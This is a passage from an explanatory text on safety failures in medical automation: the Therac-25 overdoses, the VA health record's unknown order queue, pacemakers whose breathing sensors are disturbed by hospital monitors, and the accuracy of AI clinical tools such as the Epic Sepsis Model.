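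Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25 and installed 11 of them. The software followed written rules and used no machine learning. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the main account, based on lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no authority officially investigated the accidents. As a result, much about how AECL developed the software remains unknown.

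### How software replaced the interlocks

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired electrons at a target and passed the X-rays through a cone-shaped filter that evened out the beam. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger than electron treatment did. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. The great danger was that the machine would fire an X-ray-strength beam with the turntable in the wrong position, because nothing would weaken the beam before it reached the patient.

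An interlock stops a machine from operating in an unsafe state. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had electrical circuits and mechanical interlocks that did this independently of the computer, which only made the machine more convenient to use. For the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for many of these checks and chose not to duplicate all the hardware safeguards. It also reused software from the earlier models.

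AECL analysed the machine's safety in 1983 but left out programming errors, reasoning that extensive testing had reduced them. It estimated a one in 100 billion probability that the computer would select the wrong energy, but did not justify the figure.

### The first accident in Tyler

On 21 March 1986, a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment, 180 rads of electrons to his upper back. (A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation.) The centre had treated more than 500 patients on the machine over two years. The operator settled him on the table, left the shielded room and typed his prescription at the console. The overdose happened as follows:

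1. She typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She filled in the rest and reached the bottom of the screen.
2. The program treated this as the end of data entry and began preparing an X-ray beam. Setting the magnets that bend the beam took about eight seconds.
3. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and pressed the return key several times to get back to the bottom, all within those eight seconds.
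4. Because of a programming error, the software looked for corrections only while it was setting the first of several magnets. It missed hers and kept the X-ray settings.
5. A separate part of the program positioned the turntable. It read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
6. No part of the program compared the beam with the turntable. The screen showed the corrected prescription and the words "beam ready", and she pressed B to turn on the beam.

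The machine shut down after a moment and displayed "Malfunction 54". It showed a dose of 6 units, although the operator had requested 202. The radiation was too strong for the machine's ion chambers, which measure the beam, so they saturated and gave a low reading.

The machine could stop in two ways. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset it completely. After a "treatment pause", which indicated a less serious problem, the operator could continue with the same settings up to five times by pressing P for "proceed". Malfunction 54 caused a pause, so the operator pressed P, and the machine delivered a second overdose.

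The patient felt a thump and heat after the first dose of radiation and was getting up to find help when the second hit him. The operator could neither see nor hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. She learned that something was wrong when he pounded on the door. A doctor suspected an electric shock, and the centre treated other patients on the machine for the rest of the day. Later simulations suggested that the patient, who died five months after the accident, had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose.

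### What AECL told hospitals

A sheet on the side of the machine defined Malfunction 54 as "dose input 2", and the centre had no other explanation. According to an FDA memorandum quoted in *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, the operator's manual did not mention the malfunction codes. The maintenance manual listed them without explaining them, and neither manual indicated that a malfunction could endanger a patient. An AECL technician later explained in court that "dose input 2" meant a dose that was either too high or too low.

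The operator also testified that her instructors had told her about "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. AECL gave hospitals the same impression whenever they asked about an injury.

| Date | What AECL told hospitals | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | The machine could not deliver an electron beam without spreading it | A patient in Marietta, Georgia, had suffered a severe burn, and the hospital's physicist had asked AECL whether this was possible |
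| August 1985 | US users should check the equipment by eye, and stop if a certain message appeared with an incorrect dose | A patient in Hamilton, Ontario, had received an overdose, which the letter did not mention |
| September 1985 | Changes to a switch had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude" | AECL had failed to reproduce the Hamilton fault |
| February 1986 | No malfunction or operator error could have caused a burn in Yakima, Washington, and there had apparently been no similar cases | The Hamilton overdose, and a lawsuit over the Marietta burn |
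| March 1986 | The machine could not have overdosed the Tyler patient, and AECL knew of no overdoses | All of the above |

The March statement about other overdoses comes from the Tyler physicist. It is also unclear when AECL learned of the Marietta lawsuit. The company said it was in March 1986, but an FDA memorandum dated its official notification to November 1985.

Such assurances affected a diagnosis at the Yakima hospital. To explain the stripes on a patient's skin, staff considered her chemotherapy, the slotted trays that shape the beam, and a heating pad she slept on, which they X-rayed to compare its wires with the stripes. They eventually recorded the cause as unknown. The hospital's physicist later explained that AECL's claim of a 100,000-fold improvement had persuaded them that the machine could not be at fault. They had thought of the true cause and dismissed it, whereas the operator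 in the earlier Bayes' rule example gave the true cause a probability of zero because nobody had mentioned it.

### Why operators kept pressing P

Malfunction messages were routine on the Therac-25. A therapist at one clinic reported that on some days the machine averaged 40 faults attributed to low dose rates. The Tyler operator had become insensitive to the messages. She testified that the machine often stopped, that she could not remember all the reasons, and that she would turn it back on. When a fault persisted, a technician or the physicist got the machine working again.

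In Hamilton, the machine stopped after five seconds, displayed "no dose" and paused. The operator pressed P four times, and the same thing happened each time until the machine suspended treatment. A technician found nothing wrong. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

Experience supported the operators' habit of pressing P, although it looks like complacency. If, for illustration, each of the 11 machines paused 10 times a day, 250 days a year, for two years, there would have been 55,000 pauses. Even if each of the six accidents involved several pauses, an operator who pressed P would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The operators also had no better evidence to consult, because the dose display was consistent with a harmless explanation.

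The calculation treats all pauses alike, but the differences between them were useful information. Malfunction 54 was probably rare, since two AECL engineers could not reproduce it in a day in Tyler. An operator who knew what it could mean might have treated it differently from the daily messages about low dose rates, but without an explanation it looked like another pause to clear by pressing P.

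In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make every dose-rate malfunction suspend treatment, so that operators could no longer choose to continue by pressing P. AECL instead reduced the number of times an operator could press P from five to three. That limit could not have helped the patient in Tyler, because the operator there pressed P only once.

### How a physicist and an operator reproduced the fault

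After the first Tyler accident, AECL's engineers suggested an electrical problem. An independent engineering firm found none, and the centre returned the machine to service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction while treating a man with skin cancer on his face, and the machine again displayed Malfunction 54. This time the intercom was working, and she heard a loud noise and ran in. The patient died three weeks later.

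The centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, immediately stopped using the machine. The operator remembered exactly what she had done, and the two of them repeated it at the console until they produced the message. The fault depended on typing speed. When someone typed slowly, the program finished setting the magnets before they made the correction, so the fault appeared only for people who knew the console well. Hager had to practise before he could trigger it at will.

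Hager wrote down the key sequence, which Computing Cases' *How to Produce a Malfunction 54* reproduces. His instructions are to enter an X-ray treatment, go rapidly to the bottom of the screen, immediately move back up, and change the mode and energy. The machine then displays "beam ready" as usual. When he tried to measure the dose, his first reading was about 804 rads, but he realised that his instrument had saturated. After adjusting it, he found the dose was above 4,000 rads. An AECL engineer called the next day to say he could not reproduce the fault. Hager told him to type faster, and AECL then measured 25,000 rads on its own machine.

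The operator's memory was essential because the fault left little other evidence. After the first accident, AECL's engineers had tested the machine without reproducing the message, and Hager had found its calibration satisfactory. Only someone who used the console every day knew how people typed on it.

### How users shared what they knew

On 15 April 1986, AECL wrote to every hospital with a Therac-25, telling them to stop using the up-arrow key, remove the key cap and tape the switch underneath so that it could not work. AECL did not explain why, so hospitals had little reason to accept the inconvenience of retyping a whole prescription whenever one entry was wrong. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor its hazards, and that its tone did not match the urgency. It required AECL to notify its customers again.

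Until then, users had learned about the accidents mostly by talking to one another. Around this time they formed a user group, which first met at a conference of medical physicists in August 1986. They discussed the Tyler accidents and complained about the lack of information. AECL's representative replied that the company did not want to spread rumours. Some hospitals described safety hardware they had added themselves. AECL considered one of these additions, an interlock in Vancouver, redundant, but the users disagreed. Two newsletters followed that year. In the first, the Marietta physicist listed eight problems with his machine and asked whether its safety depended too much on software.

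Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy school in Chicago, had noticed that fuses and circuit breakers on the school's older Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students started using it. This sometimes happened three times a week, and then the problem disappeared for months. After hearing about Tyler, he experimented and found that the students' unusual ways of editing a prescription triggered the same programming error. He told the FDA, which notified other Therac-20 users.

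A radiation therapist who had operated a related Therac machine in Minnesota told Computing Cases that she recalled no alert at the time of the Therac-25 accidents and thought she had first heard of them at a lecture around 1990. Her hospital had replaced its machine in 1985, so it may no longer have been on the mailing list. The lecturer proposed that hospitals limit how many times therapists retry after a fault, for example by having them call the physicist or take the patient off the table after two attempts. The therapist said that therapists still repeatedly cleared faults to finish a treatment.

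### How far better information could have helped

A good explanation of Malfunction 54 could have prevented the second exposure in Tyler, but not the first, because the message appeared after the first exposure. The operator needed to know that a massive overdose could produce a low reading, and that after this message she should check on the patient before doing anything else. An explanation that said only "too high or too low" would not have been enough, since the display showed a low dose and she would naturally have believed it.

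Information about the earlier injuries could have helped more. If AECL had told the Tyler centre in March 1986 about Hamilton, Marietta and Yakima, Hager would have had good reason to suspect the machine and keep it out of use, which might have saved the second patient. The best opportunity to prevent the second accident came between the two, when people had time to investigate, as with the maintenance log after Lion Air flight 043.

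The last accident shows the limits of learning about one fault at a time. In January 1987, a different programming error turned on the beam in Yakima while the turntable was in a position meant only for aligning the patient. The program used a counter to decide whether to check the turntable. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" during one of those passes. The console displayed no dose and the machine paused, so he pressed P, which caused a second exposure. Each exposure was probably 4,000 to 5,000 rads, and the prescription was 86. A rule against pressing P might have prevented the second exposure, but the first alone was probably about 50 times the prescribed dose.

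The following month the FDA concluded that the machine posed a significant risk of serious injury even if hospitals followed AECL's interim instructions. It had AECL recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment, and the halt lasted until August. Leveson and Turner argue that a manufacturer cannot make operators responsible for checking software without giving them a way to detect its errors. They call the user interface "really a side issue" and place more weight on the unsafe design and on AECL's failure to follow up reports.

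Users helped find the faults and also influenced the repairs. In March 1987 they met with AECL and regulators and agreed on a list of changes, although AECL refused to let the users see the source code. The final plan replaced the cryptic codes with meaningful messages and suspended treatment after any fault in the dose-measuring system. It also added hardware that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, independently of the software, and a separate sensor that let operators see the turntable's position.

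The Therac-20 is the best evidence for putting hardware protection first. Its software contained the same error that killed two people in Tyler, and Borger's students triggered it repeatedly without knowing it existed. Each time, the protective circuits kept the beam off and fuses blew.

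## Hospital automation that clinicians did not know was running

The Therac-25 displayed a message when it stopped. But in two other medical cases, neither involving machine learning, clinicians did not know that the function causing the problem existed. One was a queue in a health record system that held thousands of medical orders where the doctors who had signed them could not see them. The other was a breathing sensor in some pacemakers that could make the heart race when staff connected the patient to an ordinary hospital monitor.

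### How orders reached the unknown queue

On 24 October 2020, the Mann-Grandstaff VA Medical Center in Spokane, Washington, became the first hospital in the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to use a new electronic health record from Cerner, which Oracle bought in June 2022. Clinicians use the system to request scans, tests, referrals and follow-up visits. *New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022), a report by the VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), is the main account of what happened to many of those requests.

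An order went astray as follows:

1. The clinician entered the order and had to choose a location for it from a drop-down list.
2. The list showed every location at the facility, but only some of them worked for a given order. Cerner had to link orders to locations in the underlying software, a process called mapping, and the list mixed mapped and unmapped locations.
3. If the clinician chose an unmapped location, the system still accepted the signature and showed the order as successfully entered.
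4. The software then sent the order to a list called the unknown queue. The clinic or laboratory that should have acted on it received nothing.

Clinicians had good reason to trust the confirmation. VistA, the VA's old record system, warned them when an order was invalid and did not let them sign it. People who had used VistA for years had learned that any order the software accepted was valid. Pilots who moved from earlier 737s to the MAX were in a similar position when the "AOA DISAGREE" alert did not appear. Neither group had been told that a safeguard they relied on was gone.

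Patients noticed the problem first, when some asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. On 28 October a radiology technician told Cerner that orders were missing. The next day Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 of them, left over from the manual transfer of old orders into the new system. Cerner and some hospital staff therefore knew about the queue within a week of the launch. The clinicians who signed orders did not get a written explanation until 23 September 2021, almost 11 months later.

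Even after the discovery, hospital staff could not open the queue themselves. A Cerner employee had to send them a daily report, and staff then had to cancel and re-enter each order.

### The orders and the patients

Between the launch and June 2021, the system failed to deliver 11,043 orders, 8,531 for radiology and 2,512 for other services. Donald Remy, the VA's deputy secretary, objected that the radiology orders did not belong in the total because they came from walk-in patients and had not gone unfilled. VA OIG kept them in because radiology staff had to deal with each one. The total is a fair count of misrouted orders, but if Remy was right, it overstates the number of patients who missed care.

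The VA's health service reviewed 1,286 orders from 273 clinicians and identified 149 adverse events, or about one for every nine orders. It rated two as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. The inspectors did not verify these figures independently.

One of the major cases involved a homeless veteran in his sixties with a history of depression, who had recently screened positive for suicide risk. A psychiatrist saw him, restarted his antidepressants and ordered a follow-up appointment in four weeks. The order went to the unknown queue and nobody scheduled the visit. Six weeks after the first appointment, he called a crisis line from a park and said he planned to kill himself with a razor. Emergency services took him to a hospital, which admitted him to its mental health unit.

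The "minor" category included some long delays, because it covered any event that did not lead to an injury, a longer hospital stay or a higher level of care. One patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for a diabetes appointment. Shortly before the appointment, the patient was diagnosed with kidney disease caused by diabetes. The inspectors did not claim that the delay had caused the kidney disease.

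VA staff had identified 60 safety concerns with the new system. They ranked the queue among the three most serious and rated it "very difficult to detect". The 273 clinicians in the review had entered an average of nearly five misrouted orders each, which means many of them met the same failure repeatedly. They could not learn from it because the screen looked the same whether or not an order arrived.

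### What Cerner had told the VA

Cerner's customers had been discussing problems with the queue on a user forum since at least 2014, and a Cerner leader told the inspectors that every client had one. But VA OIG found no evidence that Cerner had given the VA any actionable information about the queue before the launch. The vice president Cerner named as its expert on the queue did not know of any either.

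After seeing a draft of the report, Cerner supplied a document stating that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020. That leader and the leader's supervisor told the inspectors they had not known of the queue before the launch, and VA officials could not produce the email that supposedly recorded the approval. Remy sided with Cerner, citing minutes from January 2020 and a workshop later that year at which, he wrote, Cerner and VA staff had discussed the queue. Oracle gave Congress a similar account in a letter summarised in HIStalk's *Monday Morning Update 7/11/22* (2022), and added that the VA had failed to provide training.

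The disagreement matters for deciding who was responsible, but in either version, ordinary clinicians did not know about the queue in October 2020. A psychiatrist in Spokane would not have learned of a decision made in a planning meeting unless someone passed it on.

Oracle also denied that the software was defective. In *Statement of Mike Sicilia*, Sicilia (2022), an Oracle executive vice president, told senators that the queue was "not a bug" and that it was a way to route unrecognised scheduling requests to people who could review them. He conceded that far too many requests had gone there and that the review had been too slow. Remy called the queue a failsafe and wrote that orders mostly went unfilled because of human error, such as data entry mistakes.

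The inspectors accepted that the queue worked as designed and removed the word "dysfunction" from their draft, but they still disagreed that clinicians were mainly at fault. Choosing the wrong location was an error only in a narrow sense, because the system had offered that location and confirmed the choice.

The queue had a reasonable purpose, as Oracle and Remy argued. When software cannot deliver an order, putting it on a list that someone checks is better than deleting it. According to Remy, the leaders of VA hospitals in the Pacific Northwest strongly opposed removing the queue once they had learned to use it, and believed that it made care safer. But it could not protect anyone in Spokane at first, because the hospital's staff did not know they had a queue to check.

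### Whether the repairs worked

Cerner removed unmapped locations from the list of choices in September 2021. In February 2022 it added a warning for clinicians who tried to use one, and from March 2022 hospitals could run their own reports on the queue.

These changes reduced the problem but did not end it. On 23 June 2022, the head of the VA's record modernisation office told the inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average. The inspectors had checked that morning and found 522. The figures may differ partly because they cover different hospitals. Remy later gave 28 as the average for Spokane alone, while the inspectors had counted orders at six medical centres. A leader who looked only at Spokane, the first hospital, would have missed most of the orders in the queue.

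Oracle delivered two more alerts in August 2022. One would appear in the clinician's message centre when the system could not schedule an order, and the other would appear when the clinician went to close the patient's chart. In September Sicilia told senators that the VA still had to test them. Shereef Elnahal, the VA's under secretary for health, was "not confident" that the problems were completely solved, according to Federal News Network's *VA ‘not confident’ EHR issues preventing future rollouts are resolved*. Oracle's *2022 Year-End Congressional Report* (2023) listed the queue among the fixes the company had delivered ahead of schedule.

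VA OIG had made two recommendations. In September 2022, it closed the one asking the VA to review why Cerner had failed to inform it as not implemented. In February 2023, it closed the other, on evaluating the queue and its repairs, as implemented.

A related fault affected the VA's hospital in Columbus, Ohio. When a patient missed an appointment, the system recorded the absence but did not add the patient to the list that would have prompted schedulers to act. VA OIG found in 2024 that this error and inadequate mental health care contributed to the patient's death. One queue had been corrected, but staff had not learned from it to look for other places where a request could be lost.

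The VA stopped introducing the system at new hospitals in 2023 and resumed in April 2026. MeriTalk's *VA Deputy Says EHRM Is Working and Back on Track* (2026) reported that VA Deputy Secretary Paul Lawrence said in November 2026 that the department was watching order queues more closely and had seen no critical safety issues since launches resumed. Later that month, an Oracle executive told Congress that the company had not yet traced any incident after the 2026 launches to the system, but that open reviews could still find a link. Congress also heard that a review of the Michigan launch had produced roughly 600 findings, most of them about education and training, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Grills Oracle Over VA Health Record Costs and Patient Safety* (2026).

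Far more cases of harm have been linked to the whole record system than to the queue. The Spokesman-Review's *Leaders of VA health record program tell lawmakers system is on track* (2025) cites internal VA data linking the system to more than 4,600 cases of patient harm, including six deaths, by August 2025. These figures cover many kinds of fault and do not show how much harm the queue caused after 2022.

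### Pacemakers that respond to breathing

A healthy heart speeds up during exercise. Some people's hearts cannot do this, so engineers built pacemakers that estimate how hard the body is working and adjust the heart rate to match. One measure they use is minute ventilation, the volume of air a person breathes in a minute:

minute ventilation = breaths per minute × volume of each breath

*Rate-Responsive Cardiac Pacing*, a 2023 review, explains that the pacemaker tracks breathing indirectly, by measuring electrical impedance (resistance to a small current) between its case and the tip of the wire in the heart. Impedance changes as the lungs fill and empty, so the pattern lets the pacemaker estimate the rate and depth of breathing. The pacemaker is a closed-loop system, so it then sets the heart rate by itself.

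In simplified form, the rule is:

heart rate = resting rate + k × (estimated ventilation − resting ventilation), up to a programmed maximum

Here k determines how strongly the pacemaker responds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the resting rate is 60 beats per minute, resting ventilation is 6 litres per minute, k is 2 and the maximum rate is 130. If exercise raises ventilation to 36 litres per minute, the pacemaker sets a rate of 60 + 2 × (36 − 6) = 120. If interference raises the estimate to 60 litres per minute while the patient lies still, the formula gives 168, so the pacemaker runs at its maximum of 130.

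Hospital monitors can cause this interference because many track breathing the same way, by passing a small current through electrodes on the patient's chest. The pacemaker picks up a mixture of its own signal and the monitor's, and can mistake it for heavy breathing. In October 1998, the FDA's *Interaction Between Minute Ventilation Rate-Adaptive Pacemakers and Cardiac Monitoring and Diagnostic Equipment* warned doctors about this. It listed pacemakers from three manufacturers and equipment that might affect them, including heart monitors, heart ultrasound machines, breathing monitors and external defibrillators.

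### Why the result looks like a heart rhythm disorder

The monitor causes the fast rhythm just as it begins to display the patient's heartbeat. *Inappropriate Rate Change in Minute Ventilation Rate-Responsive Pacemakers* (Chew et al., 1997) describes five resting patients whose heart rates rose immediately when staff connected them to monitors. Unless somebody had taken the patient's pulse beforehand, the staff had no normal reading for comparison, and the patient's heart would seem to have been racing since before they arrived. Another of the case reports that the FDA cited has "supraventricular tachycardia" in its title, the name for a fast rhythm that starts above the heart's lower chambers.

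The FDA warned that doctors might diagnose a disorder and give unnecessary treatment, or that a patient with a weak heart might not tolerate the high rate. None of the incidents it knew of had led to death or injury, and the heart rate returned to normal when staff disconnected the monitor. The alert does not establish how often, if ever, patients received unnecessary treatment.

A mistaken diagnosis could still easily persist. A drug that slows the heart's natural rhythm would not stop a pacemaker from sending its own impulses. A team worried by the lack of response might then attach a defibrillator, which the FDA lists among the equipment that can disturb the sensor.

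Clinicians who suspect the pacemaker still need to find the cause, because a pacemaker can produce a fast heartbeat in several ways. *Pacemaker-Mediated Tachycardia*, a case report, mentions interference from electromagnetic devices, abnormal signals from the heart's upper chambers that the pacemaker follows, and a loop in which the pacemaker responds to the effects of its own beats. A clinician who knows that pacemakers sometimes behave unexpectedly, but not that a monitor can be the cause, is like the operator in the earlier Bayes' rule example who knew of the automation but not what its failure looked like.

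Staff can also mistake normal pacemaker activity for a fault when the heart rate does not change. *An uncommon ECG manifestation of normal pacemaker function* describes a patient without symptoms whose heart tracing seemed abnormal. The patient's Biotronik pacemaker was sending a burst of test pulses after each heartbeat to measure impedance inside the heart. These pulses are too weak to make the heart beat, but they showed up on the tracing because the recording machine was set to make pacemaker signals easier to see.

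Manufacturers still use impedance sensors, which can be disturbed by changes unrelated to effort, such as a change in body position, according to the 2023 review. It is less certain whether a particular current pacemaker still speeds up when the patient is connected to a particular monitor. The FDA's list covers models on sale in 1998, and manufacturers may since have improved how their devices filter outside signals. Some pacemakers also have a motion sensor, which could in principle help the device discount apparent heavy breathing in a patient who is lying still. Hospital staff would need to check the manufacturer's instructions for the specific model.

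### Who could have told the clinician

| Source of information | Unknown queue | Pacemaker sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Cerner knew about the queue and supplied the screen on which clinicians signed orders | The pacemaker's manufacturer may have no contact with the hospital treating the patient |
| Employer | The VA could reach every clinician who used the system | The hospital chose the monitor, but another hospital may have implanted the pacemaker |
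| Patient | Could report that an appointment had never arrived | Could show a card identifying the device, or repeat a warning from the pacemaker clinic |

Cerner and the VA could have told everyone who needed to know about the queue by putting a warning on the order screen. Clinicians would have seen it when they needed it, without having to remember a training session.

In the pacemaker case, different companies understood the pacemaker and the heart monitor, and the patient might be the only link between them. The FDA therefore advised doctors to tell appropriate patients, or their families, about the possible interaction. This advice is useful but unreliable, because a patient may arrive unconscious, confused or without the card, and a card that gives the maker and model helps only if someone knows what to look up. The patient also has to remember the warning, perhaps years later, and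 realise that it applies to a routine heart monitor.

### Why the operator who did not choose the system is hardest to train

Training usually begins with a decision to use something, as when a hospital buys a scanner and its staff learn to run it. But an emergency nurse does not decide to use a pacemaker that another hospital implanted, so there is no purchase or first login to prompt the nurse's employer to provide training on minute ventilation. The VA's clinicians did have to learn the new record system, but they had not chosen to use the queue, and nothing in their ordinary work would have led them to ask about it.

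The employer also cannot easily tell which people to train. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 clinicians who use monitors and treats 20 patients a year whose pacemakers might react. If four clinicians attend each patient, that makes 80 encounters a year, or about one per clinician every 12 years. A lesson on this sensor would compete for time with lessons on hundreds of equally rare problems. Most clinicians who took it would forget it before they needed it, for the reasons Bainbridge gave.

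These difficulties are a good reason to change the equipment where possible. Sicilia told the senators that modern applications should need little or no training. VistA had already met that standard for invalid orders. It did not let clinicians sign them, so clinicians did not need to know where those orders would otherwise have gone. But this remedy depends on one company controlling the whole task, and no single company designs both a patient's pacemaker and every monitor that a hospital might use with it.

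A hospital can instead reduce the number of people who need the detailed knowledge. Whoever admits a patient can ask about a pacemaker, and a specialist can then look up the model. The FDA recommended that, before a procedure, doctors consider switching the pacemaker to a mode that ignores breathing. It also recommended that they regularly check whether the pacemaker's maximum rate is still safe for the patient. In an emergency there may be no time to find a specialist, but a clinician who has heard of the interaction can still take the patient's pulse before connecting the monitor, and so get a normal reading that would otherwise be missing.

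## AI in clinical software and what staff are told about it

The unknown queue and the pacemaker's breathing sensor followed written rules. Hospitals now also run machine learning inside health records, scanners and scheduling software, where staff may have no particular reason to look for it. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, a US nursing organisation, told Hagland (2026), in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, that AI had long been part of health records. He worried that developers now build clinical tools without input from the nurses who then have to work with them.

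### Where AI is easy to miss

| Tool | What it does | Who can see it | What a failure looks like to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Estimates how likely a patient is to become seriously ill | Nurses and doctors see a number or an alert | Too many alerts, or none for a patient who is getting worse |
| Image reconstruction | Turns a scanner's measurements into a picture | The technologist may see the setting, but the radiologist may see only the picture | A clean image that lacks a real detail or contains a false one |
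| Worklist ordering | Moves urgent scans up the radiologist's list | Radiologists see the list but not the reasons for its order | An urgent scan waits among routine ones |
| Staffing tool | Forecasts demand and assigns shifts | Nurses and managers see the schedule | A shift with too few nurses |
| Generated notes | Drafts a note from speech, or summarises the record | The author sees the draft, and later readers see the finished note | A fluent note with an error or an omission |

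Most of these failures look like ordinary problems. Timpani, a scheduling tool that the hospital chain HCA Healthcare developed with the software company Palantir, plans staffing 30 days ahead using nurses' preferences and forecasts of patient demand. In WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026), an emergency nurse in Sarasota, Florida, complained that Timpani created partial shifts when her department did not need them and left gaps when the department was busy. Palantir has called the nurses' union's claims baseless. A nurse on a short-staffed shift cannot tell from the shift alone whether the forecast was wrong, a colleague called in sick or managers decided to use fewer people.

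The clinician who examined the patient has the best chance of catching a mistake in a generated note. TechTarget's *After success with physicians, Mount Sinai Medical Center expands ambient AI* describes a hospital in Miami Beach where nurses say their findings aloud during an examination and software drafts the record. A nurse who has just examined the patient can compare the draft with memory, but a colleague on the next shift can't, and may not know whether a missing finding means that the nurse saw nothing unusual or didn't mention something aloud.

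Risk scores produced by AI are hard to recognise as such because hospitals used risk scores long before machine learning. The Braden scale, for example, estimates the risk of pressure sores by adding up points that experts fixed in advance. A nurse can recalculate it by hand and see how each item affected the total. A score from a machine learning model may look much the same on screen, but the nurse cannot check it this way.

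### How the Epic Sepsis Model produces an alert

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and patients do better when treatment starts early. The Epic Sepsis Model is decision support that runs inside the health record sold by Epic Systems. Hundreds of US hospitals use it. Both versions use machine learning, and they work as follows:

1. Staff and laboratories enter data in the record. Version 2 uses age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nursing assessments, medication and procedures, among other inputs, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.
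2. Every 15 minutes, the software combines the data into a score from 0 to 100.
3. The software compares the score with a threshold that the hospital has chosen.
4. If the score is high enough, the software alerts the people the hospital has selected, such as the patient's nurse or a rapid response team. The hospital can silence repeat alerts for a few hours.
5. A clinician examines the patient and decides whether to order tests or treatment.

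Version 1, released in 2018, used logistic regression, which gives each input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is an item from the record, such as a heart rate, and each b is a weight that Epic fitted to data from past patients. Version 2, released in 2022, uses many small decision trees. Fitting adds the trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can adjust this version using data from their own past patients.

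One of the inputs to version 1 of the sepsis model was whether the patient had received antibiotics. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list this among the possible reasons for its poor performance. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so the score could rise because a doctor had already acted on that suspicion. A clinician who didn't know about this input might mistake the alert for independent confirmation of the diagnosis.

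### The University of Michigan evaluation of 2021

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published the first independent test of version 1. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays (about 7%). The researchers defined sepsis by combining official surveillance criteria with diagnosis codes and signs of organ dysfunction, then checked whether the score had reached Michigan's threshold of 6.

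They reported that the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 cases of sepsis. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

- Sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that the model flagged, was 843 ÷ 2,552, or 33%. It missed the other 67%.
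- The alert rate was 6,971 ÷ 38,455, or 18% of stays.
- Staff would have had to evaluate 6,971 ÷ 843, or about eight flagged patients, to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

Clinicians had already started treating many of the patients whom the model flagged correctly. Only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics in time. If alerts are meant to find patients whom clinicians have overlooked, staff would have had to evaluate about 38 patients (6,971 ÷ 183) to find each one.

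Staff could infer very little from the absence of an alert. A patient's probability of sepsis was 6.6% overall and 5.4% (1,709 ÷ 31,484) if the score never reached the threshold. A nurse who took the lack of an alert to mean that a patient was safe would have been relying on a difference of about one percentage point.

Michigan calculated scores for all adult inpatients but displayed alerts on only a few units. Staff therefore did not receive most of the 6,971 alerts, but would have if the hospital had switched them on everywhere.

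### What hospitals had been told

Epic's documents gave the model an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Michigan measured 0.63. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that this trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. He did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but thought its definition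 was of little use to hospitals or patients. A hospital that did not know what Epic counted as a correct prediction could therefore have expected too much from the model, even if the figure it read was accurate.

Epic responded that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning hospitals must do before they use the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The company also said that Michigan's threshold was relatively low, which suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. It said a higher threshold would produce fewer false alerts and suit ward nurses and doctors better.

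This is correct about false alerts, but with a higher threshold the model cannot catch any of the 1,709 cases it missed at the lower one. Raising the threshold also does not change the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds. The argument about tuning is stronger, because the model's accuracy did vary between hospitals. Version 1 did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with cancer or several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

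Epic also denied that the model was secret. Hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs on their own systems, and customers could find its accuracy figures on Epic's UserWeb site. But a nurse would have known this only if the hospital passed it on. Similarly, Cerner's customers had discussed the unknown queue on a user forum for years before VA clinicians in Spokane heard of it.

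### The failure that nurses noticed

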